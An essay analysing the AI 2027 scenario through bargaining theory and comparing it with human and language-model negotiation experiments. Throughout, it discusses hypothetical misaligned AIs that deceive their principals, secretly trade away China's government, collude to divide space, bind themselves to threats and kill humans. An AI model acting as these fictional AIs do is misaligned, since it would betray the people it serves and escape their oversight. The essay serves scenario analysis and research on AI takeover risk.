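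The value each side puts on Earth also helps explain why, in the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, two misaligned AIs with a 10% chance of taking over get 75% of space. If only space mattered, the American AI, Elara-3, would have to be extremely cautious or very strongly averse to war to accept the other 25%. But the misaligned AIs also give up Earth, which they care little about. If the two bargain as one party and put 2% of their value on Earth, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the Nash solution gives Elara-3 25% of space when its side puts about 80% of its value on Earth, a weight plenty of people would choose.

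A heavy weight on Earth is harder to attribute to AI 2027 itself, which describes the result as cutting humanity off from three quarters of its potential and so measures potential by the amount of space. AI 2027 and the follow-up also still disagree. In the standard example, a weight of 80% on Earth would give Safer-4 only about 10% of space, so either the American overseers would have to care much more about space in AI 2027 than in the follow-up, or the other explanations would have to account for part of the difference.

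### The price of China's government

In AI 2027, DeepCent-2 gets an extra few percent of resources for letting Safer-4 install a puppet state in China, even though DeepCent-2 barely cares about Earth. DeepCent-2 can ask for more than the value of what it gives up, up to what the concession is worth to Safer-4. Safer-4 can't easily get the same help elsewhere, since DeepCent-2 is the AI inside China's government and armed forces.

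Suppose that control of China makes up a tenth of the value the American side puts on Earth, or 5% of its total, and a fifth of the much smaller value DeepCent-2 puts on Earth, or 0.4% of its total. DeepCent-2 would then accept the overthrow in return for any extra share of space above 0.4%, and the American side would give up to 10%. The Nash solution is halfway between these, at 5.2%. Calculating the whole deal with and without the overthrow gives the same answer, since the American share of space is 65.1% if China keeps its government and 59.9% if it doesn't.

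This kind of bargaining would therefore produce about "a few percent", though the weights could easily be different. If the American side valued control of China at only 2% of its total, it would give up 2.2% of space. Conversely, if the Americans gave up 3% of space and put half their value on space, then control of China must be worth at least 1.5% of everything they care about. Three percent of the stars in the Milky Way alone would be at least three billion stars, which is a lot to give up for control of one country.

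The Chinese leaders would presumably give up a lot to stay in power, but they can't make a counter-offer because they don't know that DeepCent-2 is betraying them. An AI loyal to them would refuse to trade away their power. If their survival in power made up 30% of what it valued and space 50%, it would want at least 60% of space as compensation, far more than the 10% that the Americans would offer.

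### When both AIs want nearly the same thing

The two AIs in the race ending have much less to trade. AI 2027 describes their goals as only "somewhat different". Agent-5 works for Agent-4, which roughly wants to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and make its collective more powerful. If DeepCent-2 wants what it wants in the slowdown ending, its goals are almost the same. Neither AI values human control of Earth, so neither would offer the other anything to protect it.

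If their goals were identical, the split would be 0.767 for Agent-5 and 0.233 for DeepCent-2, however many goods there were. Slightly different goals make both a little better off. Suppose there are two kinds of resources, and Agent-5 puts 55% of its value on one while DeepCent-2 puts 55% on the other. Agent-5 then gets all of the kind it prefers and about half of the other. The deal is worth 0.779 to Agent-5 and 0.270 to DeepCent-2, so DeepCent-2 gains about 4 percentage points from trade, compared with 16 in the slowdown example.

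One advantage of wanting the same thing is that both AIs can use the same knowledge. If Agent-5 proves a theorem, DeepCent-2 can have a copy without taking anything away from Agent-5. Suppose a fifth of each AI's value comes from knowledge they can share in full. Peace then saves more, and the deal is worth 0.867 to Agent-5 and 0.333 to DeepCent-2. But DeepCent-2's share of everything else falls to 17%, because it gets much of its gain as knowledge.

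The slowdown ending carries out the deal by handing out property rights, while in the race ending Consensus-1 takes on the values of both AIs. This could leave the weaker AI with nothing, even though its values are included. Suppose Consensus-1 added up the two AIs' satisfaction, weighting Agent-5's at 0.767 and DeepCent-2's at 0.233. In the example with two kinds of resources, it would give everything to Agent-5, because each unit of either kind would add more to the total that way. DeepCent-2 would do better to insist on a fixed share of resources or a rule with diminishing returns.

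The 2035 scene, in which robots have rebuilt Earth as Agent-4's idea of utopia, might reflect a small trade. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that Earth may be special to Agent-4, in which case the robots can take their material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. If so, Agent-4 could have kept Earth and given its Chinese counterpart slightly more of everything else. But the counterpart shares that utopia, so the scene is weak evidence of a trade.

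### People with no alternative

People's interests affect these bargains only if one of the AIs cares about them or the deal needs their consent. In the slowdown ending, Americans' interests matter because Safer-4 serves their leaders. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about the Chinese population, so it trades away the Chinese government. In the race ending, neither AI cares about people, and Consensus-1 kills them when they get in the way of its factories.

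People get nothing because the two AIs can divide everything without them, not simply because they are weak. A third party with no chance of winning a war would still get a share if no deal were possible without it. If all three sides valued resources in proportion to the amount, Nash's rule would share the surplus of 0.2 equally, and the third party would get 0.067 of everything.

Both governments formally have a veto, since they have to sign the treaty and replace their chips. To use it, they would need to know what they were signing and have a better alternative. In the race ending, they agree because they think Consensus-1 will want everyone to flourish. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders see only the decoy treaty and discover the betrayal around 2030. They could have refused in 2028 and tried to shut down DeepCent-2, but it was probably already running their datacentres' security.

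People who have a credible alternative get something for it. In March 2028 of the slowdown ending, the committee that controls Safer-3 argues about whether the AI should help the government's candidate in the election. It gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. In the follow-up scenario, other countries can host the escaped Agent-4, so the United States offers them 15% of its AI compute. Its closest allies also get seats with limited votes on the committee that oversees its AI. In AI 2027, other countries have no rogue AI to host, and Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South America get no such offer.

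Most Americans are in a weak position too, despite having an AI on their side. Safer-4 answers to a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials. The committee asks whether the AI's rules should weigh the interests of all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoids the question. How to divide property rights in space among people is still undecided in 2029. By then AIs and robots are on course to do almost all work, so threatening to strike would give workers little leverage. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee might keep its power forever, or might give it up, especially if some members want to share power and can call on Congress for support.

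People who get no share can still be treated well. After the coup, China holds democratic elections, and poverty disappears even in developing countries. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the long run in this ending to be very positive for most people compared with what they expected in 2025. But that outcome depends on what Safer-4's overseers choose to do, and people outside the bargain couldn't make them deliver it.

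### Is a split by power fair?

The AI Futures Project describes its misaligned AIs' demand as more than "fair", judging fairness by who would win a war. This is a strange standard, because a burglar who is likely to win a fight has no better claim to the house than one who is likely to lose. An equal share per person would give about 17% of space to the people of China and 4% to Americans, and nothing to either AI unless AIs have claims of their own.

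Dividing resources by power also rewards an AI for being able to do harm and for not caring about mass death. In the follow-up scenario, Agent-4 gets a quarter of space partly because it has been working with terrorist groups on biological weapons.

A fairer division must give the stronger side at least as much as it expects from fighting, which is 0.667 in the standard example. But fairness could still decide where in the range of acceptable deals the two sides settle, and the Americans could give part of their share to others afterwards. Treating the Chinese population better would take only a tiny part of space, so the main obstacle is that nobody in the negotiation wants to.

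In *AGI probably not 2027*, a long critique of the scenario, SE Gyges raises a different objection. The Chinese AI in AI 2027 is misaligned in both endings, and only the American one is ever aligned. This ties safety to an American victory, so a reader could easily conclude that the most important thing is for America to build superintelligence first. A defender of the scenario replied that what matters is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, whoever builds it.

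AI 2027 gives reasons why only the American AI is aligned in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain can stop and rebuild its AI because it has five times the compute, while DeepCent has fewer alignment experts and no lead to give up. An aligned Chinese AI is still possible, though. In the race ending, China's leader asks for a pause and the Americans refuse. With a pause, China might have had time to fix its AI.

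Suppose the roles in the two-good example are reversed, so that the stronger AI is misaligned and places 2% of its value on Earth, while the weaker AI serves people who place half of theirs there. With the same odds of 5/6 against it, the weaker AI gets all of Earth and none of space under the Nash solution. So people could keep Earth even if their AI were much weaker, provided that it was loyal to them and the stronger AI could be held to the deal. For anyone who cares mainly about Earth, having an aligned AI in either country matters more than having a lead in compute.

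If both AIs were aligned, they would have less to trade, because both would care about Earth. They might still trade control of particular places, with each country keeping its own territory. But neither would betray its own people, so the Chinese AI would not agree to the coup in China as part of a deal.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't defend either split as just. Their team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions while people still control the AIs. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and uses the time to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan recommends an agreement among all major world powers and lists the concentration of AI power in a few countries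 and companies as a danger. Signing early lets governments negotiate while they can still refuse. But in the plan, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, so most people would lose the leverage of their labor and have to rely on their votes to get a share.

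## Promises, threats and changing strength

A side that expects to grow weaker has good reason to sign a deal early. It also has reason to attack early, because a deal is worth little if nobody can hold the other side to it later. In the standard example the stronger side's chance of winning stays at 5/6, but in both endings of AI 2027 the balance changes quickly between late 2027 and the deals of 2028 and 2029.

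### Why a declining side may attack

Fearon called this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a change in strength must be to cause a war. In his model, two rivals divide a stream of benefits, one portion at a time. At any point either can fight, and the winner gets all the later portions, minus a fraction that the fighting destroys. The odds of winning change over time, and neither side can commit to keeping an agreement.

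The rising side would like to give its rival enough to prevent a war. It can hand over everything available today and promise a share of what comes later. But once it is stronger, it will keep that promise only if doing so leaves it at least as well off as war would. If the most it can credibly promise is less than the declining side could win by fighting now, the declining side attacks. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem, in which both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee would become worthless.

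Suppose that a war destroys a fifth of the prize, and that the weaker side's chance of winning is 0.45 now but will fall to 1/6. War now is worth 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 of the prize to the weaker side. Later, war will be worth 0.667 to the stronger side, so the weaker side can't expect more than 0.333 if it waits. It therefore attacks, and the stronger side, which could have had at least two thirds later, gets 0.44 on average. If something could bind the two sides to a split today, any share for the weaker side between 0.36 and 0.56 would be better than war for both. The stronger side couldn't solve this by handing over resources in advance, because space yields nothing in 2027.

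The declining side is sure to attack if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, is more than the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points. In the example it falls by 28, which is only just enough. If war destroyed 23%, the declining side could do better by waiting. If war destroyed 1%, a fall of just over one point would be enough, and if it destroyed half, no fall would be large enough. Weapons that make war more destructive therefore help to keep the peace while strength is shifting, and good defences can make an attack more likely.

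In the standard example, a quarter is also the threshold at which the advantage of striking first rules out any stable split. Powell showed that the two thresholds match because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of strength.

The 25-point threshold assumes the case most favorable to peace, in which the stronger side later concedes as much as it can bear. If the weaker side expects the Nash split, it expects to get only 0.233 later. It attacks whenever its current odds are above 0.29, so a fall of 12.5 points is enough to make it attack.

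Sharing information doesn't solve this problem. Two AIs could inspect each other's code, agree exactly on the odds and still fight, since an accurate forecast of the stronger side's growing lead is what drives the weaker side to attack. Clear evidence of how fast the American lead would grow might have made Beijing more willing to go to war.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that this kind of theory is incomplete, because it explains why a war starts but not how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one side. That gap matters less here because a victorious AI could delete its rival and take over the chips, although a few hidden copies might survive.

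### What waiting costs the Chinese side

The odds in the example are assumptions, but they roughly fit December 2027 in the slowdown ending, when Beijing fears that America will build a lead China can't overcome and considers going to war. The two countries' AIs are about equally capable then, which suggests a nearly even fight. Once the Americans have turned OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in compute into weapons, China's chance of winning might fall to 1/6, as in the standard example.

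With these numbers, Powell's model predicts that China will attack, but in the story it only makes vague threats. AI 2027 doesn't explain why. Perhaps a war between nuclear powers would destroy much more than a fifth of the prize. China may also have underestimated how fast the gap would grow, or still hoped for the treaty it eventually got. Powell's model suggests that these months were more dangerous than the calm outcome implies.

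The American President was gambling that China wouldn't attack. Suppose he could have signed a binding deal in December on the Nash terms, which would have given the American side 0.54. If he waits and China doesn't attack, the American share rises to 0.767. If China does attack, the American side expects 0.44. Waiting is the better bet if the chance of an attack is below about 69%. Anyone who also counted the deaths in a nuclear war would accept much less risk, but the calculation explains why a side that is pulling ahead is so reluctant to negotiate.

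The next table shows the weaker side's share for different odds of winning a war when the deal becomes binding. War again destroys a fifth of the resources, and both sides compare the deal with fighting immediately.

| Weaker side's odds | Value of war to it | Its share if war is the disagreement point | Its share if war is an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 35% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
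| 25% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1/6 | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

If China's odds fall from 45% in December to 1/6 in July, the seven-month delay reduces the Chinese side's Nash share by about half. If war is an outside option, the delay reduces its share by a third.

However, the weaker side can get the early terms only if the stronger side believes the weaker side would otherwise attack. Suppose both sides expect the Nash split later, when the weaker side's odds of winning a war are 1/6. If its odds now are 0.30, war now is worth 0.24 to it, more than the 0.233 it would get by waiting, so the threat is believable and a binding deal now gives it 0.34. If its odds now are 0.28, war now is worth 0.224, so it would rather wait. The stronger side knows this and has no reason to offer more than 0.233. The two-point drop in the weaker side's odds therefore reduces its share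 of the prize by more than ten points.

Whether the delay hurts the Chinese side also depends on whether the government or its AI is bargaining. In December, the government would have negotiated any deal. DeepCent-2 wasn't yet advising it or working inside its military, so a treaty signed then might have left the AI with nothing. Between December and July, China loses ground to America, but its AI gains influence inside China. An AI already pursuing its own goals would have had reason to steer Beijing away from both an early treaty and an early war.

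China's leaders had a further reason to fight, which even a binding treaty might not remove. Powell also modelled a country where one faction holds power and winning a war would help it to stay there. Suppose that leaders receive nine tenths of what their country gets while they rule and one tenth after they fall, and that they have a 90% chance of keeping power after a victory but only a 30% chance in a peace that leaves America dominant. With a 45% chance of winning, war is worth 0.295 to them. A treaty that gave China 0.56, the most the Americans would concede, would be worth only 0.19 to them. These leaders would sign only if the treaty also protected their position. In the slowdown ending, the decoy treaty appears to protect them, while the secret one lets Safer-4 trade concessions for their overthrow.

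### A year without enforcement in the race ending

In the race ending, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 make their first agreement in 2028, but Consensus-1 doesn't replace them until 2029, so the agreement has to last about a year without enforcement, probably while Agent-5's lead grows.

DeepCent-2 may already have been too weak for an early attack to make sense, because its odds of winning had little room to fall. If its odds in early 2028 were 1/6 and it expected them to fall to 5% by 2029, war at once would be worth 0.133 and the Nash split in 2029 would be worth 0.14. Waiting would be barely better than war, and would still leave DeepCent-2 about nine points worse off than a binding deal in early 2028. If it expected its odds to fall to zero, it would do better to fight at once.

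Another explanation is that the AIs needed each other, because the arms race was getting them factories and weapons, and a war in 2028 might have exposed them both. DeepCent-2's odds may also have improved over the year. Most of the new manufacturing capacity on both sides goes into building more factories, and China might have made up in hardware for some of what its AI lacked in intelligence. Mutual need can sustain a promise for a while, but it disappears once neither AI depends on humans, which fits with the AIs proposing Consensus-1 at about that time.

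The chip replacement could cause a dangerous shift, since each chip a side gives up makes it weaker. Powell discusses Fearon's result on bargaining over sources of strength, such as strategic territory. If small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly, one side can give ground step by step without a war. A single concession that makes the odds jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might, can lead to war. In Powell's version, the jump has to be as large as in the earlier rule, a quarter if war destroys a fifth. The gradual, matched replacement in AI 2027 should keep each step well below that size.

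Binding enforcement also frees both sides from having to stay armed forever, a cost that a simple comparison between war and peace leaves out. Powell points out that a state may attack because deterring its rival year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive America to war. In the standard example, the stronger AI's Nash share is 0.767 and war is worth 0.667 to it, so it would rather fight if guarding against its rival used up more than 13% of its share.

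### Threats and relative harm

Both sides can also influence the split by choosing what they would do if the talks failed. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to cover this. Each side first announces a threat that it will have to carry out if there is no deal. The two then bargain as before, with the result of carrying out both threats as the disagreement point. If the prize has a total value of 1 and the sides can divide it freely, this gives

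stronger side's share = ½ × (1 + stronger side's threat payoff − weaker side's threat payoff)

With ordinary war as the threat, the payoffs are 0.667 and 0.133, and the formula again gives 0.767. The result depends only on the difference between the payoffs, so a threat that would lower its maker's payoff by 0.1 and the rival's by 0.2 improves the maker's share by 0.05. A side should therefore choose the threat that would most reduce the rival's payoff relative to its own, which may be far worse for itself than the war it would prefer to fight.

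The next table adds one harsher option for each side. The stronger side's payoff is listed first. All payoffs except those for ordinary war are invented for illustration.

| | Weaker side fights to win | Weaker side fights to wreck the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side fights to win | 0.667, 0.133 | 0.30, 0.05 |
| Stronger side attacks all the rival's chips | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.01 |

The stronger side wants the largest possible gap between the payoffs, and attacking all the chips widens it whatever the rival does. The weaker side wants a small gap, and threatening to wreck the prize always narrows it. So both choose the harsher threat, and the gap is 0.39. The stronger side gets 0.695 and the weaker side gets 0.305, up from 0.233 when ordinary war was the only threat. The weaker side gains this even though carrying out its threat would leave it with almost nothing.

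Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that all the major solutions of this kind, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, agree when payoffs are transferable, meaning that each side can pass value to the other at a constant rate. Their own formula has a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, the two sides split equally the largest total they could produce together. In the competitive part, one side gives the other an amount that depends on who would win a contest over the difference between their payoffs.

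*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a short version of the theory, includes a numerical example. The best joint outcome pays one player 600 and the other 80, a total of 680, so each starts with 340. The players then compete over half the difference between their payoffs, and the first player can guarantee 100 in that contest. Adding 100 to the first player's share and subtracting it from the second's gives final values of 440 and 240, so the first player gives the second 160 of its 600.

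This agreement supports AI 2027's idea that the split comes from something like a calculation, but the agreement holds only if threats are binding and payoffs are transferable. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4's side cares about Earth and DeepCent-2 doesn't, so giving up a unit of space can't transfer payoff between them at a constant rate in every possible deal.

The assumption that threats are binding is harder to defend. If the talks failed, the weaker AI in the table would be slightly better off fighting to win than wrecking the prize, and a rival that knew this would ignore its threat. The outside option principle likewise assumes that rivals ignore threats a party would not carry out. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applied Nash's idea to rivals who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts, and found enforcement much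 less of a problem there.

The two countries' cyberattacks in the slowdown ending work something like this. Neither government has to promise to continue them if the talks fail, because both are already carrying them out. The attacks act as pressure until there is a deal, and the Americans gain from them because China is hurt more.

### Racing to commit

An AI might be able to make its threats binding by changing its own code. Kokotajlo argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that this could be disastrous. Six years later he was the lead author of AI 2027, in which two superintelligences reach a deal quickly and without a fight.

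He argues that agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, are "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. They are also "cowards" because they give in to a believable threat if resisting would be worse for them. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both do so at once, they crash.

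Committing first here means committing before learning what the rival has committed to. An agent that works out its rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to the rival's demand. So each has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other, when it is most likely to make a mistake. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AGIs that both decide early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

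One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee this. Kokotajlo replied that AIs face pressure to make commitments early, before they are wise, and that an AI can make a lifelong commitment more easily than a person can. He recalled a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't bind herself to do it. He presented this as a strong claim weakly held, but added that solving bargaining might matter even more than giving AIs the right values.

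By this reasoning, a weaker AI could benefit from being simpler. Suppose DeepCent-2 commits itself to accepting nothing below 0.33 before it has studied Agent-5. Agent-5 is clever enough to discover the commitment, and it would do slightly better by accepting 0.67 than by fighting. But Agent-5 could also foresee this and commit in advance to ignoring such demands, as a driver in a game of chicken might wear a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel.

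### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

One reply to Kokotajlo is that a sensible agent can protect itself without committing to all-out war. Suppose two people are dividing ten dollars. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The second person thinks five each is fair but is offered only four. If she accepts slightly less than five times in six, the proposer, who keeps six dollars when she accepts, gets just under five on average. He gains nothing by offering less than half, and she still usually gets her four dollars. By Kokotajlo's definition she isn't a consequentialist, since she sometimes refuses money that she would be better off taking.

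Excessive demands are harder to deter when they come from a stronger AI, because refusal leads to a war that is worth 0.667 to the stronger side. Suppose DeepCent-2 considers the Nash split fair and Agent-5 demands 0.80 instead of 0.767. To remove any gain from the extra demand, DeepCent-2 has to refuse slightly more than one time in four. It loses little on average, getting about 0.183 instead of the 0.20 on offer, but it accepts a one-in-four chance of war.

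A weaker AI could use the same policy to hold out for a larger share. If DeepCent-2 decided that 0.30 was its fair share and Agent-5 offered only 0.233, DeepCent-2 would have to refuse about two times in three. Agent-5 would then do as well on average by offering 0.30. In principle this works for any claim up to 0.333, which is twice DeepCent-2's odds of winning. Agent-5 would rather fight than concede more than that.

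The policy doesn't determine which share is fair, though, and Agent-5 can use it too. If Agent-5 considered 0.767 its fair share, it would accept 0.70 no more than three times in five. Even small, honest disagreements about fairness become dangerous. If DeepCent-2 believed that it deserved 0.25 and Agent-5 offered the Nash share of 0.233, DeepCent-2 would follow the policy by choosing war one time in six, over less than two percent of the prize. In the ten-dollar game, the proposer would have to keep a whole extra dollar to be refused that often. Small differences matter more between the two AIs because a deal saves only the fifth of the prize that war would destroy.

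Some participants in the discussion doubted that any general solution exists, because a rival can also try to shape its opponent's idea of fairness by punishing the opponent for holding the wrong one. Another suggestion is a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect, after which each party confirms or withdraws its commitment in light of what the others have done. Replacing the chips in AI 2027 resembles this delay, since it takes months and either side could still back out near the beginning.

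### Is the quick agreement plausible?

The secret talks in the slowdown ending do not resemble a commitment race. DeepCent-2 opens them by asking what Safer-4 will offer, whereas an AI that had committed itself to a demand would have stated it. Safer-4 would also find it hard to take part in such a race, because its overseers have to approve changes to its rules and can see what it does. A commitment to start a war over a few percent of space would presumably have alarmed them.

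The speed of the negotiations is also fairly easy to believe. By July 2028 both AIs think far faster than people, have watched each other for months, and can work out the likely losses from a clash before making any demand. It is harder to believe that China waited until July, given what its leaders expected to lose.

The race ending is less convincing on this point. Agent-5 finishes rewiring its own mind by mid-2028, and neither it nor DeepCent-2 has overseers who could stop it from binding itself to a threat. Both could have done so before they understood each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues say only that the two reach an agreement, not how. In later comments on his 2019 post, Kokotajlo was fairly hopeful that AGIs would handle such situations better than people do, though he still counted the problem among his top priorities. Someone with that view would naturally write a scenario in which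 the bargain succeeds, but the original post's argument implies a real chance that it fails.

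## Evidence from experiments and wars

Bargaining theory predicts that a side's share depends mainly on its alternatives, meaning what it could get without a deal. Some experiments test this by changing the alternatives and keeping the negotiators the same. Others keep the alternatives fixed and change the negotiators, which measures bargaining skill, or how well a side uses its bargaining power. That power comes from the side's alternatives and its patience. Power sets the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and skill can only move the share within that range, provided that both sides know what a war would be worth to them.

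### People bargaining in the laboratory

Suppose two people can share £10 if they agree, and one of them can walk away with £4 instead. That person gets £7 if the £4 is the disagreement point, but only £5 under the outside option principle. *An Outside Option Experiment*, by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, tested both predictions in the laboratory, and the outside option principle was more accurate. This favours a share of 0.667 over 0.767 for the stronger AI, but only if war would start by choice, and the experiment can't show whether it would.

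A broader test, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), largely refuted the theory's predictions. It varied the players' discount factors, their outside options, the chance that talks would end, and who moved first. The outcomes often wasted part of what was available. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour differed more between situations where the theory predicted a bigger difference.

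People also seem reluctant to use a strong position. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), participants earned their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's payoff was more than half of the prize, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. The stronger AI in the standard example is in the same position, since war is worth 0.667 to it. Participants responded less to their disagreement payoffs than theory predicts. If AIs behaved like this, DeepCent-2 would get more than the formulas give it, but Agent-5 has no obvious reason to share people's habit of splitting things evenly.

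The balance of power can also affect whether people settle. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (2017), Herbst, Konrad and Morath had players with equal or unequal fighting strengths bargain under the threat of a fight. When the division of the prize was proposed from outside, fights were equally likely whatever the balance of power. When the players chose their own demands, fights were more likely if their strengths were unequal. The deals reflected the difference in strength, but unequal players found it harder to guess each other's demands.

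This resembles the clash in which Safer-4 demands 0.767 and DeepCent-2 demands 0.333. An even split is the obvious choice when power is balanced, but when it isn't, there are several splits that each side could defend. Two superintelligences can discuss their demands before making them, so they should misjudge each other less often. A calculation that both accept would also serve the same purpose as the outside proposal, which somewhat supports AI 2027's description of the deal.

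### What the record of wars can test

For a long time, political scientists mostly studied wars that had broken out. When they began to count every pair of countries that could have fought, they found that war was rare. Bargaining theory predicts this, because there is nearly always a deal that both sides prefer to war. But peace would also be common if most countries had nothing worth fighting over.

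The theory predicts that a country will challenge the existing division of resources only if it expects to gain more from war than it already holds. Suppose two countries each control half of a region, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. If one country's odds of winning are 0.6, war is worth 0.48 of the region's original value to it, so it has no reason to challenge the division. If its odds rise to 5/6, war is worth 0.667, and it will demand more than half. The danger therefore comes from a mismatch between power and holdings, which can exist even when the two countries are equally strong. The demand leads to war only if private information or a commitment problem prevents a deal.

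Real wars are a weak test of this because nobody can observe each side's odds of winning beforehand. Researchers have to estimate them from things like army size, and also estimate how much each country values what it holds.

The comparison with AI 2027 is also imperfect. Neither AI holds any of space in 2028, so a change in power can't upset an existing division. Power and shares could stop matching later, if a treaty fixed the shares and one side then grew stronger. Countries in that position have often been free to demand new terms, but Consensus-1 has to enforce the treaty even against later orders.

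### Abler models against weaker ones

Negotiations between language models are closer to the case in AI 2027, and researchers can use them to measure skill separately from power. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Both got nothing if they failed to agree, so differences in their alternatives to a deal couldn't affect the split.

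The researchers paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in 480 of these negotiations, and paired the best models from the three companies with each other in another 1,440. Averaging over both roles cancels out the advantage of being the buyer or the seller.

| Pairing | First model's share as seller | As buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 65% | 52% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against GPT-5.2 | 57% | 54% | 56% |
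| Gemini-3-Pro against Qwen3-Max | 39% | 79% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 41% | 66% | 54% |

The more capable OpenAI model got the larger share both as buyer and as seller, partly because it held out longer when selling. But top models from different companies differed about as much as the large and small models from the same company, and Qwen3-Max was capable but a poor seller. So general ability is only part of bargaining skill, at least among models this close in ability.

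Patience affected the split more than which model was buying and which was selling. Liang and Xu told each model how much value both sides would lose with every round of delay. In the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was much more patient and about 26% when the seller was. Swapping the models' roles changed the buyer's share by only 17 points. Like people, the models also settled closer to an even split than theory predicts. When they negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% where theory predicted 13%, and 71% where it predicted 91%.

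*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found a clearer ranking among five models that negotiated with one another. OpenAI's o3 got the largest share in both roles, 47.2% as buyer and 77.0% as seller, or 62% on average. Gemini-2.5-Pro came second with 59%, and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash came last with 41%. The top two models were also built to reason at length before answering.

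In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them it randomly gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals about as fair as everyone else's (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant an even deal).

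Skill doesn't always help both buyers and sellers this much. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested older models and found that the choice of seller model affected prices much more than the choice of buyer model. Changing the buyer moved the average price cut by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

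All of these are shares of a surplus. In the standard example, the surplus is only the 0.2 that a war would destroy. If the stronger AI took 59% of it, as GPT-5.2 did against GPT-5-mini, its share of space would be 0.785, compared with 0.767 from an even split. Raising its chance of winning a war from 5/6 to 7/8 would be worth more than that. Bargaining skill would matter far more if war would destroy most of the prize, because most of the prize would then be open to negotiation.

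### Whether models use their leverage

Other experiments vary the alternatives and keep the models the same. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave buyers and sellers strong or weak alternatives, and more or less time pressure, in six scenarios. The models ignored these differences. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. GPT-4.1-nano reached the highest possible price of $235,000 in four of the six scenarios. This evidence suggests that each side's share wouldn't depend on its power at all.

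More recent models did better in a simpler game. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, trade cheap goods such as rice and soap with copies of themselves. Each side had a walk-away price, which changed from trial to trial. The Nash solution was the price halfway between the two. When both sides knew both walk-away prices, the average deal was within 7% of the surplus of that solution, so deals followed the walk-away prices. Negotiators who just liked even splits would also settle halfway, so the result supports Nash's solution more strongly than it supports his reasoning.

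When only one side knew the other's walk-away price, the informed side did worse with every model, although in theory it should do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 70% of the surplus as an uninformed buyer and 52% when both sides were informed. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious offer, and the informed side moved towards it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar weakness. Their models correctly worked out what the other side wanted, but this didn't reliably get them a better deal, and the opening offers largely determined the result.

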